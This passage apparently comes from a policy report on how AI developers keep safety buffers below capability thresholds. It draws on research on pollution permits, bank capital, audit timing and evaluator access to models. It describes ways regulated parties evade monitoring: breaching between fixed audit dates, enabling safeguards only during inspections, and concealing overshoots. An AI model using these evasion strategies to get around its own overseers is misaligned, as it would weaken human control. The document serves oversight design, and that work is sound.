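Part of σ comes from training, because a particular skill, such as finding security flaws, can improve much faster than the model's overall prediction error suggests. A developer can narrow this uncertainty by testing the model partway through training and stopping early if necessary. That helps only if the model doesn't improve too much between tests.

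Tests add their own uncertainty because they can fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem called weak elicitation. Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, add more.

The threshold itself may also be unclear. A developer might know what its model can do but not whether a regulator would count that as "meaningful assistance" to an attacker. This affects the buffer in the same way as uncertainty about the model, because the developer cares about how far the model's capabilities are from the threshold.

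If these sources are independent, their variances add. Suppose training contributes a standard deviation of 2 points, elicitation 2 points and later improvements 1 point. The total is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 points. Removing the uncertainty about later improvements would only reduce it to 2.8 points, while removing the uncertainty about elicitation would reduce it to 2.2. A developer therefore gains most by reducing its largest source of error.

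Some errors in estimating a model's capability mainly go in one direction. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and later improvements usually make it stronger. If a test understates capability by 2 points on average, a developer that thinks it has a 3-point buffer has only 1 point. It should correct for the average error first and then add a buffer for the variation that remains.

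The relevant σ also depends on when the threshold applies. If it applies only at release, the developer can test the finished model and add safeguards first. A surprise during training then takes time and money to address, but needn't cause a breach. If the threshold applies during training or internal use, the same surprise may put the developer in breach before it has finished testing.

Compute thresholds involve much less uncertainty, so σ and the buffer are both close to zero. The model therefore predicts bunching, a cluster of AI models just below the threshold, for compute limits that developers want to avoid. For capability thresholds, it predicts a wider gap, or no gap if enforcement is weak. On a compute scale, developers usually express the gap as a ratio, as Anthropic did when its policy set a sixfold early-warning margin. If σ is one doubling of compute, a buffer of 1.66σ means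 using about a third of the permitted amount.

### Unclear rules

Legal scholars studied the effect of unclear rules long before AI thresholds existed. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) modelled someone who must decide how much risk to impose on others without knowing exactly how much a court will allow. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks might set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway can run fewer trains or buy better spark arresters, but it can't be sure what the court will consider reasonable.

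The railway might escape liability even if it takes too much risk, so it has less reason to be careful. But each extra precaution also makes a finding of liability less likely, which gives the railway a reason to be more careful than necessary. Calfee and Craswell showed that either incentive can be stronger when a railway found liable has to pay for all the harm it causes.

Suppose, for example, that the court's standard is normally distributed around the socially best level of risk. At that level, expected harm is 100, and each further unit of risk adds 10. Under their formula, the railway has an incentive to be too cautious if the standard deviation is below about 8 units, and not cautious enough if it is above 8. As with the AI developer, a little uncertainty about the rule encourages caution, but a lot discourages it.

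They also considered a penalty that covers only the harm beyond what the standard allows. It starts at zero for a tiny violation, and in their model it never leads to too much caution. The proportional penalties above can produce a buffer, but only when the ratio of penalty to benefit is above 2. Here the ratio is at most 1, because at the socially best level an extra unit of risk does as much harm as it brings benefit. A regulator that charges AI developers only for the extra harm they cause shouldn't expect them to stay well below the threshold.

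Calfee and Craswell compare behaviour with what is best for society, so they treat excessive caution as undesirable. Likewise, an AI developer that stays far below a threshold might withhold a useful model that it could have released safely. To set a fixed fine, Calfee and Craswell divide the marginal harm by the marginal chance of punishment. A smaller fine would encourage too much risk, and a larger one would encourage too much caution. In the railway example, the fine should be about 100 when the standard deviation is 4 units and about 200 when it is 8.

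### Overshoot

Overshoot means ending up above a threshold by accident. A buffer makes it less likely but doesn't eliminate it, because the last bit of protection would mean giving up more capability than it is worth to the developer. At *R* = 10, a developer accepts a 4.8% chance of overshoot for each model. If it builds ten models with independent errors, it has a 39% chance of at least one overshoot.

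An occasional overshoot is therefore weak evidence that a developer is reckless, and a long record without one is weak evidence that its buffer is adequate. For example, a developer with a 12% chance of overshooting on each model would still get through five models without an overshoot about half the time.

The risk is much greater if the developer underestimates its uncertainty. Suppose it believes that σ is 1 point and keeps the 1.8-point buffer from the table, but σ is really 3 points. Its chance of overshoot is then 28% instead of 4%. This is a serious problem for frontier AI developers, who have little data for estimating σ because they train only a few of their largest models and change their methods between them.

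A developer that discovers an overshoot can report it and hold the model back until the safeguards are ready, or it can say nothing. The uncertainty that made it cautious is gone, so its choice again depends on Becker's comparison of the gain with the expected loss. If the penalty is fixed, a developer that decides to stay in breach also has no further reason to limit the model's capability, so an accidental breach of 1 point could become a deliberate breach of 10. A lower penalty for developers that promptly report an overshoot would make silence less attractive, but it would also reduce the buffer they keep to avoid one.

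### Evidence from paper mills

Pollution permits provide a good test of the idea, because regulators have years of data on how close factories come to their limits. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied 251 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 28 American states. Their data covered 168 months between 1990 and 2004, with 1997 missing. They looked at two kinds of water pollution: biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), which measures waste that uses up oxygen as it decays, and total suspended solids, which are particles in the water.

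The mills kept large buffers. On average, they discharged 38% of the BOD and 31% of the solids their permits allowed, and only about 1% of mills broke a limit in a typical month. Economists call this over-compliance, which means performing better than the rule requires.

States issued only 39 fines for these kinds of violations over the whole period, with a median of $9,000. Shimshack and Ward examined what happened to the other mills in a state during the year after one mill was fined. They compared each mill with its usual performance and adjusted for the season, national trends, inspections and the mill's long-term trend.

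After a fine on another mill, the average mill reduced its discharges by 2.4% of its permitted amount. Because most mills were already far below the limit, this cut actual discharges by about 6% for BOD and 8% for solids. The fined mills themselves made larger cuts, equal to about 6% of the permitted amount for BOD and 9% for solids, but each fine influenced many more mills than the one it punished.

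Mills well below their limits also cut their discharges after another mill was fined. At the 25th percentile of the state-wide distribution, where mills discharged about 17% of the BOD they were allowed, discharges fell by 2.6 percentage points. At the 90th percentile, where mills discharged about 75%, they fell by 4.1 points. The difference was larger for solids, which fell by 2.2 points at the 25th percentile and 5.7 at the 90th. Without uncertainty, a mill at 17% of its limit would have no reason to react to another mill's fine.

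The operators of such a mill might still worry about violations, because its discharges vary. The microbes that clean the wastewater are sensitive to temperature, acidity and other conditions, and equipment sometimes fails. About half of all BOD violations came from mills whose median discharge was less than 50% of the limit.

Shimshack and Ward tested this explanation by estimating how much each mill's discharges varied unpredictably. From this they calculated how much a small increase in the mill's target would raise its expected fine, both for a flat fine and for one that grew with the violation. The increase depends on the density of outcomes at the limit for the flat fine, and on the probability of exceeding the limit for the growing fine, as in the two buffer formulas above.

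For BOD, mills at greater risk of an accidental violation cut their discharges more after a fine, under both assumptions. The risk of a solids violation had no clear effect on solids discharges, but mills with a high risk of a BOD violation did cut their solids more, probably because the same treatment removes both. Similarly, if general ability drives both hacking skill and biological knowledge in AI models, a developer that holds a model back to stay below a cybersecurity threshold may also end up further below a biological one.

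Shimshack and Ward explain why buffers changed after a fine, but they didn't try to explain why mills already discharged so little. Local pressure, customers, or treatment equipment that comes only in large sizes could account for part of that. A permanent buffer of 60% or 70% is therefore not evidence that rare fines are enough to create one.

Two checks make the effect of fines more credible. In a simple comparison of the year before a fine with the year after, discharges from mills other than the fined one fell by 5.2% for BOD and 9.6% for solids. When Shimshack and Ward randomly shuffled the fines among mills, the effect nearly disappeared.

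Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, tested the link between variation and buffers more directly. Using monthly data from across the United States for 1991 to 1999, they found that plants with more variable discharges had lower median discharges, as the buffer formula predicts when uncertainty is moderate and enforcement is strong enough.

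### What happens when enforcement weakens

Under the formula, a lower chance of detection also shrinks the buffer. Chakraborti's *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution* examined 264 large municipal plants in Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Virginia between 1990 and 2010. After water quality monitoring fell by 70%, the affected plants raised their BOD discharges by 18% to 39% compared with a control group. This monitoring covered the surrounding water, not the plants' own pipes, so even indirect checks seem to have influenced the plants.

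Stronger enforcement doesn't always help. *Certainty of Punishment* studied manufacturing facilities with American water permits between 1995 and 2001. Making punishment more likely or more severe could increase pollution when enforcement was weak. When enforcement was already strong, both changes reduced pollution, and making punishment more likely worked better. The buffer formula can explain why a small increase in enforcement might have no effect, since *R* could remain below the level at which a buffer is worthwhile, but it can't explain why pollution would increase.

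Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found that one additional fine reduced the violation rate among a state's mills by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. For AI, this suggests that a public penalty against one developer could lead several others to widen their safety buffers, provided they believe the regulator would treat them the same way.

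### Why AI developers may keep smaller buffers than mills

The comparison with paper mills is weakest on how much a company gains by getting closer to the limit. A mill sells the same paper whether its wastewater is slightly cleaner or dirtier, but capability is much of what an AI developer sells. The value of each extra unit, *b*, is therefore likely to be larger relative to the penalty for a developer, which lowers *R* and shrinks the buffer.

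Mills also measured their discharges in agreed units and reported them to the regulator every month. Employees who deliberately falsified the reports risked prison, and inspectors visited about once a year to check the reports. The low violation rates therefore come from a system in which mills reported often and only verification relied on occasional audits. An AI developer that tests its own models and publishes only some of the results can hide an overshoot far more easily.

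A mill also gets a new reading every month, so it can learn how much its discharges vary and correct a bad month in the next one. A developer may go many months between major models. If it has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't take them back after discovering that the model exceeded the threshold.

### Evidence from bank capital

Banks face a similar choice. Regulators require them to hold a minimum amount of capital, which is money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses. A bank's capital varies with its profits and losses, so a bank that keeps only the minimum could fall below it after one bad year. Most of the theory treats capital above the minimum as insurance against that.

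*Bank Capital and Risk-Taking* (Milne and Whalley, 1998) models a bank that has uncertain income and can't raise new money from shareholders. A regulator audits the bank at random times. If its capital is below the minimum, the regulator closes it and the shareholders lose all future profits. To reduce that risk, the bank retains its earnings until its capital reaches a target above the minimum, and only then pays dividends.

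The size of the buffer doesn't depend on the minimum. If the regulator raises the minimum, the bank gradually builds up capital until its buffer is as large as before. Milne and Whalley concluded that minimum requirements have little lasting effect on how much risk a bank takes, and that the frequency of audits matters much more. In the AI illustration, too, moving the threshold moves the target by the same amount, as long as *b*, σ and the expected loss stay the same.

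More variable income makes the bank keep a larger buffer, though the increase is less than proportional. As in the AI model, the buffer would start to shrink at extremely high levels of variation, but in the bank model this doesn't happen at economically realistic values. In the main example, the bank aims for capital worth about 1.2 years of expected earnings, and fewer than 0.1% of banks fail each year. Quadrupling the variation and halving the value of future profits raises the target only to about 1.4 years of earnings, while the failure rate rises to about 8%. So a larger buffer can go with a much greater chance of breaching the limit.

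Less frequent audits reduce the buffer. At first the effect is small, but below a certain audit frequency the bank keeps no buffer, pays out as much as it can and takes the greatest possible risks. That frequency is higher for banks with variable earnings and lower for banks with valuable future profits. A bank that has already fallen below the minimum also takes as much risk as possible, since a lucky gamble might save it and an audit would close it anyway. Its position resembles that of the AI developer that overshoots the threshold and then has no reason to stop.

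*Bank Capital Regulation With Random Audits* (Bhattacharya, Plank and colleagues, 2000) calculates the asset value at which a regulator should close a bank so that the owners of a solvent bank gain nothing by taking more risk. In the paper's main example, with an average of three random audits a year, the regulator should close the bank when its assets fall below 1,308. If the regulator could observe the assets continuously, a level of 1,260 would be enough.

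The required level rises almost linearly with risk. As the yearly variation in the value of the bank's assets goes from 5% to 10% to 15%, the owners' stake at which the regulator should close the bank rises from 1.6% to 3.6% to 5.6% of the bank's total value. The regulator can set a lower level if it audits more often. These figures are for the regulator's rule, not a buffer the bank chooses. An AI regulator could similarly set a stricter threshold for developers whose models are hard to predict or that it can audit only rarely. It would need to know how unpredictable each developer's models are, just as Bhattacharya and colleagues assume the regulator knows how risky the bank is.

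Bank capital is an imperfect guide to AI for other reasons. Banks measure capital in money under established accounting rules, but dangerous capabilities have no common unit. A bank's capital also rises and falls with its earnings, so the bank can rebuild a buffer by retaining profits. AI capability usually rises from one model to the next, so a developer that wants to restore its buffer has to hold back a stronger model or remove abilities from it while competitors keep improving theirs.

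The largest difference between banks and AI developers is the penalty. In Milne and Whalley's model, a bank's owners lose the entire business if it fails a single audit, so a profitable bank keeps a buffer even when audits are fairly rare. An AI developer that expects only a fine would need a higher chance of detection to keep the same buffer, and otherwise it may keep none.

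## How the frequency and timing of audits change the incentive

The detection probability *p* has so far described a single period with one chance of an audit. But a developer might run a model without the required safeguards for a week or for two years, and the longer the breach lasts, the more likely an audit is to occur during it. How much a given number of audits deters a developer also depends on whether it knows the dates in advance.

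### How detection builds up

Suppose audits come at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and the date of the last one gives no clue to the date of the next. Divide a breach that lasts *w* years into *n* short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λ*w*/*n* of containing an audit, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λ*w*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*w*). The chance of at least one audit during the breach is therefore

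1 − e^(−λ*w*)

For a four-month breach, *w* is one-third. One audit a year gives a 28% chance of an audit during the breach, and one a month gives 98%.

| Average audits per year | One-month breach | Four-month breach | One-year breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 28% | 63% |
| 2 | 15% | 49% | 86% |
| 4 | 28% | 74% | 98% |
| 12 | 63% | 98% | Almost 100% |

These figures assume that every audit finds the breach. If each audit has an independent 60% chance of finding it, the effective rate is 0.6λ, and the four-month figures fall to 18% for yearly audits and 91% for monthly ones. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an auditor who overlooked a hidden model in March will probably overlook it in April for the same reason. If the auditor can never detect 40% of breaches, changing the schedule cannot raise the detection rate above 60%.

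The length of a breach matters most when the gain comes all at once. Suppose launching early without safeguards is worth 100 to a developer, and it would lose 500 if caught. The breach is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 20%. With one perfect audit a year on average, a four-month breach isn't worthwhile, but a one-month breach is. Deterring the shorter breach would take about 2.7 audits a year. The developer therefore has a reason to launch first and install the safeguards a few weeks later. If the gain builds up evenly at 25 a month, shortening the breach to one month doesn't make it worthwhile, because the developer gains 25 but has an expected loss of 40.

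### Audits that look back

A snapshot audit shows only what is true on the day, while a look-back audit examines preserved records, such as training logs, test results and saved copies of earlier models, so it can find in December a breach that ended in June. If developers must keep their records for *K* years, the chance of detection rises to 1 − e^(−λ(*w* + *K*)), where λ is the average number of audits a year and *w* is the length of the breach in years. With an average of one audit a year, keeping records for a year raises the chance of detecting a four-month breach from 28% to 74%, and keeping them for five years raises it above 99%.

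Rare look-back audits therefore delay detection more than they prevent it, and a delay weakens deterrence fairly little. Suppose the records are permanent, audits come once every five years on average, and the developer discounts future losses at 10% a year. Its expected loss is still 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two-thirds, of the full 500. This is about 333, compared with 142 for a four-month breach under yearly snapshot audits.

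The delay matters much more to everyone other than the developer, because a look-back audit can lead to punishment for a breach but can't undo it. In this example, five years pass on average before anyone discovers the breach, by which time criminals may have used the model and the developer may have gone bankrupt.

It also depends on records that the developer itself keeps. A similar problem arises in air pollution monitoring, where local agencies often run the instruments that determine whether their own area meets the standard. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States for shutdowns at times convenient for the local agency, and found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI regulator could treat a missing record as a breach in its own right, so that a developer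 gains nothing by losing it. Auditors can also retest saved models years later with better methods, which they can't do with most records.

### Fixed dates and surprise visits

If a breach starts by accident, audits on fixed dates are more likely to catch it than audits at random times. A yearly snapshot audit on a fixed date has a 33% chance of falling within a four-month breach, compared with 28% for random audits at the same average rate. With two evenly spaced audits a year, the figures are 67% and 49%. Random audits do worse because they sometimes come close together and then leave a long gap. But a developer that breaches deliberately has no chance of being caught if it starts the day after a fixed audit and finishes before the next one.

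Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out the best schedule for inspecting a firm whose product is either good or bad. The firm's private effort affects how quality changes over time, and outsiders learn the quality only through inspections. The firm's income depends on its reputation. The regulator announces a schedule in advance and wants the firm to make full effort throughout.

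The firm's incentive at any moment depends on how soon it expects the next inspection. A distant inspection has less weight in the firm's decision, because quality may change again before then and because the firm values later income less. For example, using the paper's formulas, suppose an inspection today has a weight of 1 and one in a year has a weight of 0.37. The firm makes full effort only if the expected weight of the next inspection is at least 0.5.

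On a fixed schedule, the firm is most tempted to slack off right after an inspection, so inspections can be no more than 8.3 months apart. As the next date approaches, the incentive becomes stronger than it needs to be. Random inspections averaging one a year keep the weight the firm puts on the next inspection at exactly 0.5 every day, so a random schedule achieves the same effort with about 30% fewer inspections.

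Random inspections have a drawback if the regulator also wants the information for its own sake, because some fall shortly after the last one, when there is little new to learn. Varas and colleagues found that reviews on a fixed schedule are best when the main purpose is learning, and that random inspections are best when the main purpose is to create incentives. Their examples are aircraft checks for learning and restaurant hygiene inspections for incentives.

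If both purposes matter, the best schedule may combine fixed and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a period with no inspections. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool for random inspection. In the example above, if the period lasted six months, the regulator would have to inspect 65% of firms as soon as it ended and the others at random, at an average rate of once a year each. The average gap between inspections would be about ten months.

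For AI, fixed dates suit tests of whether a model has acquired a dangerous ability, since the regulator needs to know and the developer can't easily remove the ability in time for the test. Surprise visits suit safeguards that a developer could switch on just for the inspection, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Varas and colleagues' model leaves out fines, but they expect direct financial incentives to strengthen the case for fixed dates, because the firm would be less tempted to slack off.

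Look-back audits also reduce the need for surprise. If every breach leaves a permanent trace, a developer that has breached once will fail the next audit whenever it takes place. Fixed and random audits can then deter breaches equally well for the same cost, as long as a breach doesn't affect how long the developer stays in business.

Suppose instead that neglecting safeguards brings a 50% chance each year of an accident that shuts the developer down. An audit exactly a year away loses half its deterrent effect, because half the time the accident comes first. Unpredictable audits at the same average rate deter better, losing only about 41%, because the extra deterrence from early audits outweighs what is lost from late ones.

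The opposite can happen when an investor audits a start-up founder. An honest founder may finish the project before the audit, so the investor doesn't have to pay for one, while a founder who has diverted the money never finishes. If honest projects have a 50% chance of ending each year, the investor pays for a fixed audit after one year 50% of the time and for a random one 59% of the time. Either audit catches the dishonest founder, so the fixed date is cheaper. A developer that neglects safeguards is closer to the first case.

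Fixed dates can also work well when companies must report their own breaches. In Wagner and Knoepfle's *Relational enforcement* (2021), the inspector gets the most compliance from periodic inspections, which it suspends while the other party is reporting a breach. That result assumes the inspector can't commit to a schedule, and an inspector who could would do better with random inspections.

Commitment is harder to demonstrate when there are few companies. A regulator of a thousand restaurants can show that it inspects about a hundred of them every month, but a regulator of five AI developers does too few audits to show a steady rate. With random audits averaging one a year, each developer has a 14% chance of going two years without one, and might conclude, like the firm in Lukyanov's model, that the auditor lacks the capacity to audit. The regulator could hold an announced audit of each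 developer every year and add surprise visits by lottery. The announced audits would show that the regulator is still active, and the lottery would prevent developers from relaxing between them.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested whether polluters take advantage of a public monitoring schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency relies on more than 1,200 sites to measure particles in the air. To save money, it lets many of them sample only once every six days, and it publishes the calendar a year ahead. Those sites take no readings for the regulator on the other five days, but a NASA satellite passes over every morning. Zou used the satellite's images from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days.

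Around sites that took samples every six days, the air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays. This gap disappeared after monitoring stopped, and sites that took samples every day had no such gap. Nothing else obvious follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most likely cause.

The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days averaged 1.6%, but it rose to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when its air had recently been clean. Zou's evidence suggests that somebody in the counties near the limit was reducing pollution on monitored days, and wasn't making up for it by polluting more on the others.

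Local governments may be part of the explanation, since they face penalties if their county fails. Zou examined public air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less or otherwise reduce pollution, in 346 cities and metropolitan areas. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day.

A developer close to a capability threshold is in a similar position to a county close to the pollution limit, but it has more control over its response. A city can only ask thousands of drivers and factories to cut back, whereas a company can change which model its staff use with a single decision. The reaction to a published audit date could therefore be much larger than 7%. However, unlike pollution that blows away, training a model leaves files behind, so a look-back audit could catch some of what a snapshot would miss.

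### Extra inspections in India

More audits don't necessarily produce more compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which an Indian environmental regulator doubled the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing the plants it suspected.

In their experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But compliance rose only slightly, and the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters.

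The likely reason is that the extra inspections went mostly to plants that were unlikely to be punished heavily. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. It also kept its costly punishments largely for extreme polluters. In the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the programme cost a plant about half as much as a normal one, because it was less likely to reach one of these polluters. In Becker's terms, the experiment doubled the chance of an audit, but *L* was small for most of the plants that got the extra visits, so *pL* hardly changed.

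Duflo and colleagues then used a model of the regulator's behaviour to compare inspections the regulator chose with the same number assigned at random. The chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting. Better information would have reduced emissions further.

The Indian experiment tested a random choice of whom to inspect, while Varas and colleagues recommend random timing, so its result doesn't contradict the case for surprise. An auditor of AI developers can keep its dates secret and still concentrate on the developers, models and safeguards that worry it most. Because there are only a few frontier developers, it can visit all of them, and targeting mostly means choosing what to examine at each one. A second audit that repeats an easy check of paperwork could be as ineffective as the extra visits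 in India.

### Growth between checks

The mills and plants in these studies change slowly, whereas an AI developer's models may become much more capable before the next check. The developer's safety buffer therefore has to cover capability growth as well as error.

If an ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A developer that tests for it only once a year, and doesn't want to cross the threshold between tests, can start the year with a model at no more than one-eighth of the threshold. The next table shows the highest safe starting level for other test intervals, as a share of the threshold.

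| Time between tests | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 89% |
| 3 months | 59% | 71% |
| 6 months | 35% | 50% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 25% |

The four-month figure is an assumption, and different abilities can grow at very different rates. Training compute provides a rough comparison. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months. More efficient training methods make abilities grow faster than compute alone would suggest, while diminishing returns make them grow more slowly.

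The developer needs a buffer for test error as well as for growth between tests. If a test has a standard deviation of half a doubling and the developer would otherwise keep a buffer of 1.66σ, test error adds 0.83 doublings. With tests every three months, the total is 0.75 + 0.83 = 1.58 doublings, so the model should start at about 33% of the threshold. With yearly tests, it should start at 7%. Adding the two buffers is slightly too cautious, because the model gets close to the threshold only towards the end of each interval.

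The pace of growth is also uncertain, and longer intervals between audits magnify that uncertainty. If an ability's doubling time could be anywhere from three to five months, the ability will grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in three months, but by a factor of 5 to 16 in a year.

A developer can reduce the growth part of the buffer by testing more often and stopping training when necessary. With yearly tests, a developer that starts three doublings below the threshold and grows steadily towards it gives up an average of one and a half doublings over the year. With tests every three months, it gives up an average of three-eighths of a doubling. The more valuable capability is, the more a developer gains from testing often, even if nobody requires it.

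Outside auditors can't stop a model from improving after an audit, so their conclusions go out of date. If a yearly audit finds a model at half the threshold and its ability doubles every four months, it will reach the threshold eight months before the next audit. The auditor could ask the developer to report each doubling of compute or measured ability, and schedule audits by those reports. The developer would then have an incentive to report late, but a later auditor could check the training logs to see when each doubling took place.

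### Detecting a secret advance in time

Growth also shortens the time available to respond to a breach. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two rival states that agree to pause the development of more capable AI when one is six months ahead. If the state that is behind secretly continues, it will catch up with the paused leader after 12 months. The leader must discover the cheating before then so that it can restart its own programme while it is still ahead.

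In Gan's example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't find out in time. Cheating without timely discovery therefore gains a state 0.7 over keeping to the pause. If the other state does find out in time, both race and the cheater gets 1.0, which is 2.2 less than if it had got away with it. Under Becker's condition, a state no longer gains on average from cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

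If discoveries arrive at random, the rate needed to reach that chance is

rate of findings = −ln(1 − *g*/*L*) / *w*

With *w* at 12 months, this comes to about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. If each audit has only a 60% chance of finding the cheating, audits would have to take place every 19 months.

At this rate, a state that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding. Deterrence only requires that cheating be a bad bet, which is much easier to achieve than making it fail. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would require a rate of ln(10)/12, or about 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the original rate. Reducing it to 1% would require twelve times the original rate.

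The difference matters more because deterrence can fail. A government might overestimate its ability to hide, value victory more than its rival supposes, or cross a limit by accident.

In the example, the states can't afford enough monitoring to prevent cheating, because both must pay for it and neither will pay more than it gains from the agreement. The most they would accept is 0.056 findings a month, which detects cheating in time in only about half of cases.

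Even deterrence eventually becomes too expensive. Computing capacity doubles every six months in Gan's model, including during the pause, so a state that starts cheating later catches up faster. After a year, the 12-month window shrinks to 8.6 months and deterrence requires 0.045 findings a month. After two years, the window is 5.7 months and the required rate is 0.067. Achieving the required rate costs more than the states are willing to pay after 18.9 months, and the agreement can no longer hold. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If the leader took two months to restart its programme after a discovery, it would last only 10.9 months.

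Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive victory. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, after the planned restart at 36 months. If only that final level mattered, this kind of cheating would not benefit the follower. The more robust result is that the required rate of findings is inversely proportional to the window, so halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring needed.

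### What changes for a company

Gan's formula also applies to a company, but the law can change the formula's inputs. The only punishment a state faces in the model is that its rival starts racing again, and nobody can make that punishment harsher. A government can increase a company's loss by raising fines or restricting its business, until the company has nothing more to lose.

The table compares the rates for a 12-month window. The company gains 100 from a breach.

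| Aim | Findings per month | Average time between findings |
|---|---|---|
| Deter a state in Gan's example | 0.032 | 31 months |
| Deter a company that would lose 500 | 0.019 | 54 months |
| Deter a company that would lose 1,000 | 0.009 | 114 months |
| Find 90% of breaches in time | 0.19 | 5 months |
| Find 99% of breaches in time | 0.38 | 2.6 months |

Doubling the penalty roughly halves the audit rate needed for deterrence but leaves the last two rows unchanged. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for rare audits only if the aim is to discourage deliberate breaches, because they don't help an auditor find an accidental breach before it does harm.

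Look-back audits are more useful against companies than against states because a company can't escape a penalty by finishing first. A state that wins a race may be beyond punishment, but a developer that launches a prohibited model in March is still subject to the law in December. With good records, the prospect of an audit years later may still deter a company, even if an audit could prevent harm only within a few weeks.

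An audit can prevent harm only if it finds a breach while the breach can still be reversed. An auditor can have a model switched off if it runs only on the company's own computers, but not once the company has published the model's weights or thieves have copied them. A regulator might therefore need an audit before the release of any model with public weights, while occasional audits could be enough for other models.

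The states in Gan's model withdraw if the burden of monitoring outweighs its benefit to them, whereas a company has to accept the audits that the law requires. But the company can lobby against those audits or move some of its work to another country, so there is still some limit on how burdensome they can be.

### What frequent audits cost

Each additional audit helps less than the one before. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a developer begins a four-month breach, which will cause $200 million of harm when it ends unless a random audit finds it first. One audit a year prevents an expected $5.7 million of harm. Adding a fifth prevents another $1.5 million, and adding a twelfth less than $150,000. If an audit costs $1 million, the regulator should conduct six a year. If it costs $3 million, it should conduct two. These figures leave out deterrence, which makes the first few audits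 more valuable because they also reduce the chance that a breach begins.

Audits have drawbacks besides the fee. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits slow development and safety teams, and that giving auditors access to technical information creates security risks. Safety work slows because the people best able to answer an auditor's questions about a dangerous model are often those who would otherwise be making it safer.

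Gomez and colleagues compare different kinds of audit within an AI company. Audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they are expensive, can delay a release, and go out of date fastest as models and methods of attack change. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three or more could appear between yearly audits. The results of checks on security, access and monitoring stay current for longer, and those of checks on who has the authority to stop a release stay current longest. It therefore makes sense to audit these parts at different frequencies; a company might test models before each release and review its board's oversight once a year.

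The cost of more frequent checks also depends on how much of the work is the same each time. At the pollution sites that Zou studied, sampling every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year, and daily sampling cost about $41,000. Each reading on the six-day schedule cost about $340, while each extra one would have cost about $66. Daily sampling at the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule would have added about $12 million a year to a national monitoring budget of $48 million and eliminated the unmonitored days.

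Records of computing use could be expensive to set up but cheap to read afterwards. A thorough test for dangerous abilities is expensive each time, because specialists have to design new tasks and spend time drawing out what each model can do. A regulator with a limited budget could monitor computing use continuously and use sudden increases to decide when to pay for a thorough test.

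## What auditors can observe

An auditor can visit a developer in breach and leave without finding anything. The examples so far have used fixed values for *d*, the chance that an audit finds an existing breach. To find one, the auditor has to examine the right model, establish that it is above the threshold, and establish that the required safeguards, report or permission is missing. Suppose the chance of getting through each step, given the one before, is 60%, 70% and 80%. Then

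*d* = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.34

Because the chances multiply, a zero at any step makes the whole audit useless, however good the auditor's tests are.

### Access to the model

Evaluators distinguish three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send it prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets them fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change everything inside the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these depths with the information that evaluators receive about the model.

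| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of its safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full test reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

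Deeper access mainly makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Nobody can try every prompt, so a black-box tester who finds nothing may have used the wrong prompts. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model's safety training normally hides. White-box methods can reveal some abilities that prompting misses.

Developers can let testers observe more without giving them access to the model's internals. They can provide a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or let testers read the reasoning it produces before answering. Both help testers distinguish a model that can't do something from one that won't.

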